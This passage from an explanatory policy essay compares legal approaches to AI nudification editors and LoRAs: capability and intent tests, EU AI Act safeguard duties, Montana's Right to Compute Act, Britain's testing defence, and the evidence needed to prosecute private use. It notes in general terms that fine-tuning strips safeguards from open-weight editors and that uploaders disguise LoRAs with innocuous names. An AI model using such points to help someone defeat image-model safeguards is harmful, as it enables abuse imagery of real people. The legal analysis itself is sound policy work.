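| Function, as in Minnesota | The operator of a website breaks the law if the editor undresses people on request; a downloaded copy is a harder case | Possibly lawful, because it generates new pictures and doesn't undress a person in an existing one |

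A capability test would ban a large share of current editors. Seven of the nine models that Bouchaud and Semenzin tested undressed a person when asked, and most of those models have plenty of lawful uses. The test would also be difficult to apply to LoRAs, which can't draw anything by themselves and can help make either film posters or NCII, depending on the files people combine them with. It would ban nearly all LoRAs of real people if it covered every possible combination, but might ban none if it covered each file separately.

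The intent test protects the editor's developer, but it is easy to evade. An uploader can call a LoRA "portrait style 4" and not mention sex. Mai and colleagues note that prosecutors may have to rely on how a model circulated, how people advertised it, and its accompanying prompts and filenames. Another option could be to measure specialisation, for example by testing how readily a model produces sexual images compared with other content, or how much a LoRA adds to what the base model could already do. Neither measurement can prove intent, because even a strongly sexual model may be intended only for lawful erotica.

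Minnesota's test suits websites better than local use. A regulator can check what a website does without proving why someone built it, but a developer doesn't obviously "control" a copy on someone else's computer. The skill exception would cover photo editing by hand and might cover someone who combines several models and adjusts them carefully. It probably wouldn't cover an editing program that needs only one typed sentence, even if installing it took an afternoon, because the skill has to go into making the picture. As local programs become easier to use, fewer will qualify for the exception.

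### Duties to add safeguards

The European Union added nudification systems to the practices banned by its AI Act, effective 2 December 2026. The ban depends partly on whether a provider has put reasonable safeguards in place, so it can apply to developers who intend no abuse.

The AI Act exempts much free and open-source software from its requirements, but not from its bans. But the Act treats a model as only one component of an AI system, which also needs parts such as a user interface. The bans therefore apply more clearly to a company that releases a ready-to-use image editor than to one that publishes only weights. Someone who builds an app on those weights and offers it to the public would be responsible for the app.

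Reasonable safeguards are hard to define when users can alter the model. No open-weight editor could currently meet a rule that safeguards must survive any change a user might make, because fine-tuning defeats the protections researchers have tested. But if a filter that anyone can delete were enough, developers could comply without doing much to stop determined users. A more workable standard would be based on what the developer did before release, such as filtering the training data, testing the model after fine-tuning and supplying a filter that is on by default. This would still allow open-weight releases but make careless ones riskier for the companies behind them.

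The EU AI Act's duties don't apply to people who use AI purely for personal purposes. Someone who makes non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) at home is instead subject to national criminal law.

### The right to compute

Some American lawmakers want to limit government restrictions on computer owners. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 turns the argument that a computer should do what its owner wants into a legal test. It covers government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes. If such a restriction infringes on their rights to property or free expression, it must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

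The Act protects only lawful purposes, so it doesn't legalise abusive images. One example it gives of a compelling interest is protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes. A Montana law against sharing NCII would therefore be unlikely to conflict with it. The state would find it much harder to defend a rule requiring every computer to scan its owner's pictures, because that would affect all users in order to catch a few. For the same reason, a ban on software made only for abuse would be easier to justify than a ban on general image editors.

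Montana's law can't block federal legislation or bind other states. It would protect local use mainly by pushing the state's lawmakers towards punishing particular acts instead of controlling the machines.

### Permission to test

Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act creates a "technology testing defence", which lets the British government authorise approved organisations to test whether an AI system can produce child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. Mai and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the government was still implementing the defence. The United States has no equivalent.

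The defence could be especially useful for open-weight developers, who have to find problems before release, and for checking whether results from harmless stand-ins hold for real abuse material. It would also make it fairer to require developers to use reasonable safeguards, since they can hardly show that a safeguard works if testing it is a crime.

Authorised testers would still have to decide whom to tell about weaknesses. In computer security, researchers usually tell the software's maker and wait for a fix before publishing. Mai and colleagues point out that the operators of nudification services profit from the weaknesses, so a warning would only help them evade detection. Generative AI also has no central body to coordinate such reports.

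### Enforcement on a private computer

A law against private use can work only if someone brings a case to the authorities' attention. Anderegg allegedly did this himself by sending images over Instagram. As an example with an invented number, suppose that each time someone shares an abusive image, there is a 5% chance that a company or recipient reports it. Someone who shares one image has a 5% chance of at least one report. For someone who shares 20, the chance is

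1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A person who shares nothing creates no such risk, although a partner may find the files, or police may search the computer for another reason. The evidence police would then need depends on the offence.

| Offence | What prosecutors would look for |
|---|---|
| Making an image | prompts, unfinished versions, or a watermark that matches a model on the device |
| Possessing an image | the file, and proof that its content is illegal |
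| Sharing an image | messages, uploads, and reports from companies or recipients |
| Possessing an abuse tool | the tool, and evidence of what its maker designed or intended it for |
| Failing to add safeguards | tests of the public release, with no need to search anyone's home |

A watermark can help where making an image is a crime but possessing it isn't, as with NCII of adults in England and Wales. It can show that a picture came from the same model that is on the suspect's computer, which makes it less likely that the suspect simply downloaded it. It doesn't prove that the suspect made the picture, because other people have copies of the model.

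NCII cases also require proof that the picture shows a real person. This is usually straightforward for a nudified photograph if investigators have the original, but harder for a fully generated picture, which may resemble someone by chance. Mai and colleagues describe a study in which software matched synthetic faces to real people in the training data, but human reviewers thought some of the pairs did not look alike. Tattoos and skin marks can help identify people in photographs, but it is unclear whether they are reliable in generated images.

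If police find a model but no pictures, they might try to treat the model as an illegal image. British and American guidance already treats data that can be converted into a picture, such as a zip file, as equivalent to the picture. But unlike a zip file, which returns exactly the picture someone put into it, a model mostly generates new ones. Researchers have partly reconstructed training pictures from the weights of some LoRAs, which are small add-ons to a model, so the comparison may work better for a LoRA trained on one person than for a large base model.

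Investigators could also test whether a model was trained on a particular illegal picture. Such tests work better on small LoRAs trained heavily on a few images, but they aren't yet reliable enough for court, where even a low rate of false matches could lead to an innocent person's conviction. A suspect may also have a general editing model and a LoRA of a neighbour, neither of which is an abuse tool by itself. Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions under the new laws against generators in either country, so nobody knows how judges will handle these problems.

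People who make these pictures privately will usually go unpunished, even where making them is illegal. The offence still matters when someone discovers the pictures, as Molly Kelley did. Prosecutors in England can charge the maker for creating them, even if the maker hasn't shared any. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, American federal prosecutors would have to wait until the maker published a picture or threatened to.
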